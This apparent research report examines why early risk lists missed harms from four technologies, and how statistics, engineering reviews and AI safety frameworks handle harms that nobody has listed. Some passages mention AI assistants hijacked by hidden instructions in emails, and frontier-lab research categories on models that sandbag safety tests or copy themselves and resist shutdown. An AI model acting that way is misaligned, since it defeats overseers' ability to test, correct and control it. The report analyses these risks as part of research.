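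There is still little evidence that the automated sorting is reliable. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius, who built the original tool, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently sorted ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on the same kind of scale as in the OWASP comparison. The best language model matched the experts' level of agreement on every classification, but only after the researchers revised its instructions using the same ten incidents.

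Fixed categories are an even bigger problem for detecting new kinds of harm. One of the classifiers that Lambros and Wilson tested always chose one of OWASP's 20 risks, although about 38% of the 1,200 hand-checked incidents fitted none of them. Many of these were familiar problems outside the list's subject, such as face recognition software misidentifying people. But the classifier would also have put a completely new harm into an existing category, and the resulting table would have made the list look complete.

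The study of 499 generative AI incidents avoided this because its two readers could add categories as they went, which is how they identified the AI-written text that overwhelmed magazine editors. A program limited to the MIT subdomains might have filed those cases under the devaluation of human creativity, and nobody would have noticed a new problem. Letting the software answer "none of these" helps, but not enough to replace human readers. When Lambros and Wilson gave a more advanced model that option, it recognised only about half of the incidents that fit none of the categories.

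## Why the lists missed harms, and whether better exercises help

Incident databases hold thousands of cases, but only the graded records of the four technologies show whether anyone described a harm before it happened. Together they cover 28 documented harms. For each harm, the table gives the best grade that any early list for that technology earned. The table therefore shows what experts collectively knew, which is probably more than any one company had read.

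| Technology | Early lists | Harms | Named | Underrated | On no list | Strict coverage | Lenient coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Scattered warnings, 1996–2011 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Social media | Three lists, 2007–2009 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 38% | 75% |
| Self-driving cars | RAND (2014) and NHTSA (2016) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Language models | Lists and papers, 2016–2021 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 73% | 100% |
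| **All four** | | **28** | **15** | **8** | **5** | **54%** | **82%** |

Someone who relied on a single list would have missed more harms than someone who pooled them. Recommender systems had no general list, but for social media, self-driving cars and language models, the best single lists named 10 of 24 harms (42%) and had a lenient coverage of 67%. Pooling the lists raises those figures to 58% and 88%.

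Coverage is higher for the newer technologies, but this is weak evidence that experts got better at foresight. The pool of documents for language models is larger than the pools for social media and cars, and adding a document can raise the score but not lower it. Harms missing from the lists have also had only five years to emerge since the 2021 lists, compared with 17 since the last social media list.

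The numbers are also small. Recommender systems and language models together have 15 harms, and experts named nine of them. If those nine had been picked at random, there would be about a one in seven chance that they included at most one of the four recommender harms. The count also gives the mass killings in Myanmar the same weight as cheating by students. The grades, and the sorting of causes below, are judgements that another reader could dispute.

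### Six possible causes

Each of the explanations below fits at least one case, and none fits them all.

| Possible cause | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' profession set the scope | ENISA, a security agency, listed worms and phishing but nothing about elections | NHTSA, a car safety regulator, didn't foresee a car dragging an injured pedestrian |
| The product or business model changed | Early writers studied software that predicted ratings, and social networks later ranked posts by predicted engagement | Russian operatives deceived voters with fake profiles, which ENISA had described in 2007 |
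| The harm appears only at mass scale | Experts considered one stranded robotaxi, not hundreds needing the same remote staff | A single email can hijack an AI assistant |
| Users and attackers adapt | Outsiders learned to hide instructions in text that a model reads | Resnick and Varian predicted planted ratings in 1997 |
| The harm is gradual, with no clear event | Dependence on a chatbot grows over months of private conversation | Weidinger and colleagues expected cheap text to undercut creative work |
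| Companies had commercial reasons not to look | The 2008 Task Force, whose members included Facebook and MySpace, didn't warn of compulsive use | OpenAI published a list of ways to misuse its own GPT-2 |

Experts' professions seem to matter mostly by shaping which examples come to mind. ENISA's experts understood how a fake profile deceives people, but they pictured an advertiser behind it. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* warns that assessments led by experts may overlook effects on social behaviour and policy, which is roughly what happened here. The gain from pooling lists is consistent with this explanation, though adding more lists by the same kind of expert might have helped too.

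Every list missed two of the recommender harms because the products later changed. Product change also helps explain why the lists missed the hijacking of AI assistants. But there were sometimes early signs of the change, since Resnick and Varian already knew in 1997 that software could measure reading time.

Adaptation by adversaries does not explain the missed harms well. Of the 28 harms, 14 involve someone who deliberately cheats, attacks or exploits others, and experts named eight of these. They named seven of the other 14, which are accidents and side effects. Security specialists, who wrote several of the lists, routinely think about what a criminal would do next.

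When a harm builds up gradually, people seem to have more trouble ranking it than thinking of it. Livingstone and Haddon mentioned addiction in 2009 but couldn't rank it, because hardly anyone had studied it.

The commercial explanation is the hardest to test, because a company that avoids looking for a harm leaves little evidence. ENISA, a public body, also omitted compulsive use, so the Task Force's membership can't be the whole reason the Task Force left it out. Ordinary inattention may be enough to explain the omission. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who build prototypes with language models. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while prototyping, but none of the six without it did.

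### Imagination, ranking and action

Boyarskaya and colleagues blame missed harms on "failures of imagination", a phrase they take from Arthur C. Clarke. At first sight, the record suggests a different explanation. Only five of the 28 harms were on no list. Another eight were underrated, and the remaining 15 happened even though someone had described them fairly accurately.

That comparison understates the failures of imagination. In the pooled record, experts seldom ranked a harm too low. More often they described it in the wrong form. Compulsive use of social media is the only clear case of bad ranking, and self-harm content involved both errors. Experts had pictured the other six harms differently. For example, they expected fake videos of politicians, but not of schoolgirls or other private people. If these six count as failures of imagination, the total rises to 11, far more than the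 failures of ranking.

How a list ranks harms matters more to a reader who has no other list. The 2021 taxonomy of language model risks underrated student cheating and dependence on chatbots, although other documents had given both more weight.

The 15 named harms are still the largest group, but not all of them reflect negligence, because no one could have eliminated some of them, such as bullying. The clearest failures to act involve self-driving cars. RAND warned in 2014 that drivers would rely too much on automation, and Tesla recalled two million cars over the problem in December 2023. Imagining more risks would not have helped the people who crashed in between, because this one had already been named.

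### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote about the control of technology, offered a more general explanation in 1980, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that while a technology is young and can still be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

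*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that many of a technology's effects become visible only after people use it widely and adjust their lives to it. It adds that wide use also creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Chatbots fit this description well. The public had barely used them in 2021. By 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and any restriction would have affected some who relied on it.

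Experts named 15 of the 28 harms from the four technologies early, but this doesn't refute the first half of Collingridge's claim, which was about knowing enough to justify control. That takes more than a description of the harm. In 2007, ENISA could explain how face recognition would link people's profiles, but it couldn't show how likely this was or how many people it would hurt. A social network could reasonably have asked for evidence of both before giving up a popular feature.

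The main objection to the dilemma is that societies have controlled many technological risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology often carries old dangers, because "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Even when a factory uses a new process, regulators already know what its lead or sulphur emissions will do. This probably helps explain why NHTSA did well. Although its staff had never regulated a robotaxi, they knew what happens when a vehicle fails to yield to a fire engine.

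The article also challenges Collingridge's leading example, nuclear power. It attributes about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and estimates that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. The comparison doesn't adjust for how much electricity each source produced, but it shows that an industry can contain a danger it can't fully calculate. The article credits backup safety systems for this, along with the small number of plants, which skilled organisations run and regulators can watch.

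Those conditions are rarer for the other technologies. According to the article, risks are hardest to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology is a broad capability with many uses. The first description fits social media and the second fits language models. Yet the pooled lists for language models had the highest coverage of the four, which suggests that controlling those risks was harder than foreseeing them.

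The second half of the dilemma is also open to objection, because a company can change software such as a feed or a chatbot overnight with little technical work, whereas a city can't easily move its roads. But being able to change software easily doesn't guarantee control over its harms. Meta agreed to cap children's daily use only after years of litigation. On X, people kept following activists they had found through the algorithm even after researchers switched it off. A developer also can't recall an image generator once people have downloaded it.

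*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and argues that changes in science and innovation have made them doubtful. It also points out that Collingridge criticised the dilemma and spent much of his effort on ways around it. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected these. For instance, he recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring systems that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake. A network of many small units is easier to correct than a few huge ones. This advice doesn't require anyone to predict the harm, so it could help even with the five harms that no list contained.

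### Impact statements

Several groups have tried to improve the prediction of harms. In the largest experiment, the NeurIPS machine learning conference required every paper in 2020 to include a statement of its possible effects on society. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read statements from the conference's 1,899 papers in random order and stopped at 300, when new ones added little.

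| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

These shares include benefits as well as harms. Researchers usually described efficiency as a benefit, and didn't always say whom it would help. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but only 10% mentioned timing, usually just whether the effect would be immediate. Users' mental health was not among the 11 subjects that Nanayakkara and colleagues tabulated, though many of the papers were too theoretical for that to be a fair test.

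The exercise probably came too late to change much. The statements mostly read as if researchers wrote them after finishing the work, partly because the conference announced the rule when many projects were nearly complete. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers, the majority spent less than two hours on their statement.

Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 statements and found a narrow idea of harm in them. Some researchers treated harm as damage to a company or as a mass disaster, and overlooked people whom the system could harm even if they never used it. Checklists may not fix this, because a general checklist can limit what people look for. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams filled in one of three existing forms for an imaginary video chatbot. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine harms, but noted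 that they had hardly been tested.

### Tools that suggest harms

Newer tools use language models to help people think of possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid in which each row is a group a system might affect and each column is a way the system could go wrong. For a hiring system, one square might pair job applicants with being wrongly rejected. The tool turns each square into the start of a short story, which online workers and GPT-3 complete by describing what happens to the person.

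The grid addresses a weakness in the early lists. Livingstone and Haddon considered how hateful posts would affect a child who read them, but not how the posts would affect the people they were about. A row for those people would at least have raised the question.

In five scenarios, including hiring and disease diagnosis, 98 workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples, of which only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. Workers and GPT-3 together also found a wider range of harms than either did alone. For content moderation, workers named an average of 13.9 kinds of harm for each affected group, GPT-3 named 12.9, and both together named 18.5. But the combined set was twice as large, with three answers from workers and three from GPT-3 in each square, and doubling the number of workers might have added variety too.

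Nine specialists who reviewed the results said they found harms they wouldn't have thought of. Some also pointed out that people using the tool have to read through hundreds of harms instead of having to think them up.

Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of their own tool, Farsight, which shows developers news of past AI incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms. They recruited 42 employees of a large technology company. Each spent up to ten minutes listing harms from software that summarises emails, then practised on another product with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version of it, or an existing written guide. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser without any aid.

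| Aid used for practice (14 people each) | Average change in number of harms listed |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.4 |
| Simpler version of Farsight | +3.0 |
| Written guide | −0.1 |

Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the study, judged the extra harms no more likely or severe, on average, than the earlier ones. They didn't know which aid each person had used. But they agreed little more than they would have by chance, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in quality.

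The change in how people thought is more encouraging. Before using Farsight, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the product and for what, and considered people affected indirectly. They still said imagining uses was the hardest part. Weidinger and colleagues set aside risks that depend on specific applications, so this kind of practice might have helped with their taxonomy's weakest area.

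Group exercises have had similar results. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people, with and without an AI assistant. For a companion chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 48% more impacts, but that total includes benefits and remedies. They listed 20% more risks, 96 compared with 80. For a system that allocates kidneys, teams with the assistant listed 46 risks, compared with 42 without it. With so few teams, differences of that size could be due to chance.

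Govers and colleagues also noticed that people's own suggestions dealt more with slow effects on society, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. The assistant steered teams towards whichever of the six areas in a DeepMind risk taxonomy they hadn't covered, so teams using it may miss harms that the taxonomy leaves out.

### Testing predictions against events

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, came closest to a test over time. Their tool takes a description of a new product and picks out past incidents that might hold lessons for it. They developed it on products and incidents recorded up to October 2024, then tried it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o rated the tool's choice of incident above that of a simple text search for 128 of the products (85.3%), close to the 86.2% in the original trial.

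This shows that the tool kept working as products changed quickly, with autonomous agents rising from 1% of the products in the earlier period to 18% in the later one. It doesn't show that the tool predicts harm, because GPT-4o judged which old incident looked more relevant and nobody checked whether the product went on to cause anything similar. GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool, so the test was not fully independent, although GPT-4o agreed with a human reader on 86% of a sample of 50 choices. Twenty-one people also rated their own risk plans more highly after using RiskLens, but Tang and colleagues had no control group, and people may well think a plan has improved after spending an hour or more on it.

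A tool that searches past incidents also can't retrieve a harm that has never happened. It is better suited to the 15 harms that experts had already named, where a vivid example might persuade a developer to act.

None of these studies compared its predictions with later events. Doing so would mean asking some teams to use a tool and others to work without it, keeping their dated lists, and waiting several years for independent investigators to document what went wrong. Running the exercise on an old technology would be quicker, but the participants would already know much of what had happened, and any language model helping them would have been trained on accounts of it.

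Ratings of plausibility are a poor substitute, because some of the worst harms would have sounded far-fetched. In 2007, a panel of ENISA's experts might well have given a low score to the idea that a company in St Petersburg would pose as American voters on a site for sharing photographs with friends.

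## Estimating how many harms a list has left out

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many things are missing from a list without knowing what they are. Much of the method comes from ecology. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would find in two more years. Safety engineers can use similar formulas to estimate how many new types of incident they will see in a further period, though the formulas rest on assumptions that are less suited to new technologies than to butterflies.

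Take an invented database of 40 incidents, which its editors have sorted into 15 types.

| How often a type appears | Types | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 5 | 5 |
| Twice | 2 | 4 |
| Three times or more | 8 | 31 |
| **Total** | **15** | **40** |

### The chance that the next incident is new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the Good–Turing estimator while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. It uses only the number of types seen exactly once (f₁) and the total number of incidents (n):

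chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

In the example this is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. If the 40 incidents arrived in random order, the last one had a 5 in 40 chance of being a new type, because five of the incidents share their type with no other. The next incident should have about the same chance of being a new type.

The argument requires every incident to be an independent draw from an unchanging mix of types. Even then, 40 incidents are too few for a precise estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's mean squared error can be as high as about 0.62 ÷ n. For 40 incidents, that is a typical error of about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. With 4,000 incidents, it falls to about 1.2 points.

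An error of one percentage point is enormous if the true chance of encountering a new type is one in 10,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can keep the error small relative to the unseen share for every possible mix of types. If every type in a database has appeared at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

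### The number of missing types

Chao1, which takes its name from the statistician Anne Chao, also uses the number of types seen exactly twice (f₂):

number of unseen types ≥ about f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In the example this is 25 ÷ 4, or about six, so there are at least 21 types and the database contains at most about 70% of them. This is consistent with the Good–Turing result that known types will account for 87.5% of future incidents, because the missing types are mostly rare. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) distinguishes the number of unseen types from their combined probability.

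The formula comes from an idealised case in which all types are equally common. If each type appears λ times on average, the numbers of types seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the middle figure and dividing by twice the last gives λ² ÷ λ² = 1, the figure for types never seen. Real types differ in how common they are, and the rare ones are more likely to stay unseen, so the true number is usually higher than the formula gives, which is why Chao1 is treated as a minimum.

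Chao1 is also very sensitive to how people sort the incidents. Suppose an editor splits one of the types seen twice into two, such as fraud by email and fraud by phone. There are now seven types seen once and one seen twice, so the estimate jumps from about six missing types to about 25. The Good–Turing estimate rises only from 12.5% to 17.5%. If software can only sort incidents into existing categories, both estimates will tend towards zero as incidents accumulate, however many new kinds of harm occur.

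### Two teams and their overlap

A company without incidents to count can ask two teams to list hazards separately. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next:

total hazards ≈ (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) ÷ hazards on both

If team A lists 20 hazards, team B lists 15, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25 different hazards, so about five are missing. Team B found half of the hazards on team A's list. If it also found half of all hazards, its 15 must be half of 30.

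That last step fails if the teams think alike. If there are really 60 hazards, but 30 of them are so far outside both teams' training that neither could find them, the teams could search the other 30 independently and produce exactly the lists above. The formula would still give 30, although 35 hazards would be missing rather than five. If the teams instead deliberately divide the work, they will have few hazards in common and the estimate will be too high.

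The formula works well for one pair of early social media lists and badly for another. Of the eight later harms graded earlier, ENISA's list contained four in some form and Livingstone and Haddon's contained four, with two on both. The formula gives 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8, which is exactly right, though with numbers this small the match was partly luck. The Task Force's list contained three of the eight, all of which were also on Livingstone and Haddon's. For that pair the formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which implies that the two lists together had missed nothing. They had missed four of the eight, because both groups were writing only about children. ENISA's experts had a different focus, so comparing their list with Livingstone and Haddon's gave a much better estimate.

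### When the technology changes

All three estimators fail when the technology changes. For example, a company might have records of 1,000 chatbot incidents in which every type appears at least twice. The Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates are then both zero. If two teams study the chatbot and write identical lists of harms, the overlap estimate is zero too. The company then lets the chatbot read users' email, and a stranger hijacks it with an instruction hidden in a message. The records and the lists both cover the earlier chatbot, which could not be hijacked this way because it did not read email.

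The company could restart the count after each major change, but the estimate would then be least reliable just after a release, when there are few incidents to count and people most need to know how many harms are missing.

### Nuclear and chemical plants

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a serious accident by combining the frequency of each starting event, such as a burst pipe, with the chances that the safety systems fail. Their total leaves out any accident that nobody modelled. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the resulting doubt "completeness uncertainty" and explains how to handle it in its handbook NUREG-1855 (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*).

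The handbook separates known gaps from unknown ones. A plant's operator may know, for example, that its model doesn't cover earthquakes. The operator can extend the model or show that even the worst credible outcome of an earthquake would add very little to the total risk. If the operator doesn't justify leaving something out, the NRC can reject its application.

This approach works only for gaps that somebody has noticed. For unnoticed gaps, Drouin and colleagues point to other methods, such as safety margins. A vessel that can withstand twice the expected pressure gives some protection whatever causes the pressure to rise. Even analysing known gaps depends on imagination, because a "credible" outcome is one that relevant experts could believe.

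Chemical engineers have tried to measure how much their reviews miss. Their standard review is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen if, for instance, the pressure were higher than intended, the flow were lower, or the flow went in the wrong direction. Suokas noted in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (1988) that people often criticised such analyses as incomplete, but hardly anyone had tested them scientifically.

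*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) reports one of the few early tests of how many hazards a list leaves out, carried out at a small Danish plant that distilled methanol. While engineers were designing the plant, a team used several methods to identify about 200 significant sources of hazard. Checks during start-up revealed about 20 more that nobody could have seen on a diagram, so the team had found roughly 90% of the known total at the design stage. The true share may have been lower, since Taylor and colleagues had to assume that no hazards remained undiscovered after start-up.

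No single method was enough. The HAZOP team had no operating procedures to study, so it missed many of the mistakes an operator could make. A separate review caught these by asking what would happen if someone carried out each step too early, too late or not at all. A 20-minute check against a list of causes from about 2,000 past accidents then found another hazard. The combination worked because the methods started from different information, and comparing two teams' lists is useful for the same reason.

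In the last days of testing, the engineers realised that a single electronic fault could open a valve and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the problem during design, but had written an ambiguous instruction for fixing it. Counting this hazard as found would have made the review look more complete even though the danger remained.

Hospitals use a related method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which staff list the ways each step of a treatment could go wrong and score them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared such lists for two antibiotics with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Thirteen of the incidents (59%) were of a type on the lists, and seven of the other nine were missed doses. The probability scores had little relation to how often staff reported each failure.

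This is a harder test than the Danish one because the incidents came from a separate record, whereas the Danish engineers were mostly comparing their own earlier findings with their later ones. Neither figure would apply to a chatbot, but the 59% figure for a familiar hospital procedure shows that a structured review can miss a lot.

*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is growing. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she argues that HAZOP and similar methods rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents. She says these assumptions are no longer complete partly because of how engineers now use computers.

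### Driving scenarios nobody has seen

The car safety standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that engineers don't yet know about. It covers cars that are dangerous even though no part has broken, for example because the software can't interpret what the cameras see. Engineers who follow it sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They make the known hazardous scenarios safer by redesigning the car or restricting where it can drive, and they look for unknown ones through road tests and simulations. They can't count the ones they haven't found, so they have to argue from the results of their search that the remaining risk is acceptable.

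UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers cars that drive without human supervision. It requires a company to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its car is safe enough. The standard contains long lists of things to consider, but the company must also keep looking for evidence on the road that its argument was wrong, and correct the argument when it finds some.

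Neither standard gives a simple rule for when to stop searching. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes one. It compares the search to working out how many packets of football stickers it takes to complete an album. If a type of scenario has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *S* independent samples is (1 − *p*)^*S*. For a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, that chance falls to 1% after about 46,000 samples.

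In one example, engineers have collected 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types. A simulation shows that 46,561 samples would be enough to have a 99% chance of seeing every type, including a hypothetical new one with a probability of one in 10,000. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that they haven't missed a type that common. Ruling out a type ten times rarer would take about 513,000 samples. Missing such a type could matter a great deal, because a fleet that met a million scenarios a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

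The rarest type of scenario largely determines how long the search takes, and the number of types already known makes little difference. Someone therefore has to decide how rare a scenario must be before it is safe to ignore, and Hauer and colleagues admit that this is difficult. They also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur mainly in mountains. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) address part of that problem by asking whether the collected scenarios cover all the relevant conditions in which the car is meant to drive.

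### Why a count doesn't measure severity

An engineer who knows that a list is missing five hazards still doesn't know whether they would cause bruises or deaths. In 1982, Taylor and colleagues therefore defined completeness both as the share of hazards found and as the share of the expected loss found.

The share of hazards a review finds can differ greatly from the share of expected loss it covers. A plant might have 20 hazards, 19 of which cost $10,000 a year each. The last causes a $10 million accident once a decade on average, or $1 million a year. A review that misses only the last hazard would be 95% complete by number but 16% by expected loss.

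Incident records are especially poor evidence about severe harms, which are usually rarer than mild ones. All the hospital incidents described above caused little or no harm, but the staff had scored some possible failures as capable of causing major injury. A statistician using only these incidents could have estimated how many mild problems were missing from the list, but would have had no data on severe ones.

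### Ord's estimate for unforeseen catastrophes

The most extreme harms can't be estimated by counting past cases, because an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, has never happened. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of one over the next 100 years from unforeseen human-caused risks at about 1 in 30. He gave the same figure for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values, and 1 in 6 for all existential risks together.

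Ord based the 1 in 30 mainly on a historical argument, not a calculation from data. If the leading scientists of 1930 had listed the existential risks of the following century, they would have missed most of the risks in his book, including nuclear weapons. He saw no sign that people had since slowed down in discovering such risks or creating new ones. He also said that any of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which gives a range of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for this one.

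The comparison with 1930 is good evidence that today's list is incomplete, but much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because none of the risks that the scientists of 1930 would have missed has yet caused an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the whole argument and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen risks at 1 in 300. But leaving those risks out of the total treats their probability as zero, which is harder to defend than Ord's number.

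### Probabilities for what nobody can describe

Philosophers and economists have asked whether such an estimate makes sense. In the standard theory of probability, a person starts with a complete list of possibilities and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%. Someone who knows the list is incomplete can add an entry for "something else", but it is unclear how new evidence should change that entry's probability. Evidence changes the probability of a theory according to how well the theory predicted it, and "something else" predicts nothing in particular. It is also hard to say how bad "something else" would be.

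In the 2013 paper *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø argued that when a person discovers a new possibility, the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that a fault is in the sensor and a 40% chance that it is in the software. She then learns that a nearby radio mast could also be the cause, and gives that a probability of 20%. Under their rule, the sensor falls to 48% and the software to 32%, still in the ratio of three to two.

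Her 20% doesn't come from the rule. In a 2017 paper, *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. They showed that if such a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, they imply a probability of making such a discovery and a value for whatever it turns out to be. This gives the probability a meaning but doesn't show that it is accurate. A careless company's choices could imply a one-in-a-million chance of an unlisted harm.

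In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject the rule about relative probabilities as a general requirement. They describe someone who sees their partner, supposedly working late, enter a close friend's house. The person thinks an affair is much more likely than an innocent friendship. Then somebody suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party. That would explain the secrecy, so the person should now think an affair is less likely, relative to friendship, than before.

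Their objection implies that a company that discovers a new harm can't always just add a row to its risk list and scale down the others, because the discovery may change how it should interpret evidence it already has. If engineers had blamed a series of data leaks on careless staff and then learned that outsiders can hijack an AI assistant, they would need to reconsider what caused the leaks as well as add the new harm.

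We can still use the record of earlier lists to reason about undescribed harms as a group. Of the 28 documented harms from the four technologies, five (18%) were on no early list. If the 28 were a random sample of harms from new technologies, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 8% to 36%. They aren't a random sample, and harms that no one has documented could push the share higher. Even so, the record gives a starting point for estimating how many ordinary harms a list has left out, without anyone having to imagine what they are. It doesn't give one for Ord's estimate, because none of the 28 came close to threatening humanity's survival.

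## What AI safety frameworks provide for harms not on their lists

A company that knows its risk list is incomplete still has to decide what to do about harms that aren't on it. The leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out the risks they assess and what they must do about each one. The European Union and California have also written rules for the most capable models.

The table compares five of these texts: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026.

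| Text | Risks listed | How a new risk gets added | What applies to an unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | It must pass five tests | Other company policies |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | The company revises its policy | Other company policies |
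| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, faster AI research, misaligned AI | The company revises its framework | Other company policies |
| EU Code (July 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Developers must look for further risks | The same duties, if the developer judges the risk to be systemic |
| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI, evading control | Legislators amend the law | Nothing in this law |

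### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for adding a risk. It tracks a capability, which means testing for it before each major release and preparing safeguards, only if the resulting risk is:

- plausible, so that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable, so that tests can closely track the potential for that harm
- severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars
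- net new, meaning that nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible remedy exists.

A harm that nobody has imagined fails the first test because nobody can describe how it would happen. Most documented harms from language models fail the third test. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-related fraud in 2025, and the third test's threshold is more than 200 times that. The annual total is close to the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but the law counts only damage from a single incident, and the average loss was about $40,000.

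The tests would also have excluded some serious harms from earlier technologies. Suppose a social network had used them in 2009 to decide whether to track incitement to mass violence. The harm would have been severe and irreversible, but the risk might not have counted as new, because radio stations had already incited genocide in Rwanda in 1994. Nobody had a test that could measure how much a social network would add to that risk, either.

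OpenAI keeps a second list for risks that it can't yet measure well or that could weaken its other safeguards. These "research categories" include models that underperform on purpose during safety tests and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to study them and to publish summaries where feasible. It can therefore list a risk that it only partly understands, but someone still has to identify the risk first.

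OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its list of tracked risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continuous process for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. Version 2 has no process by that name. Instead, OpenAI says it will review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. Version 2's change log describes 12 key changes but does not mention this one.

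### Persuasion leaves the list and returns

Persuasion was one of four risks OpenAI tracked in 2023. It graded models from "low", for text about as persuasive as a poor article, to "critical", for text that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The "medium" grade covered models that would significantly help scammers and political campaigners.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from its tracked risks and didn't make it a research category. OpenAI argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would continue to ban political manipulation, study how its models affect users' emotional well-being, and investigate influence operations. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared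 to no longer treat persuasion as a core risk.

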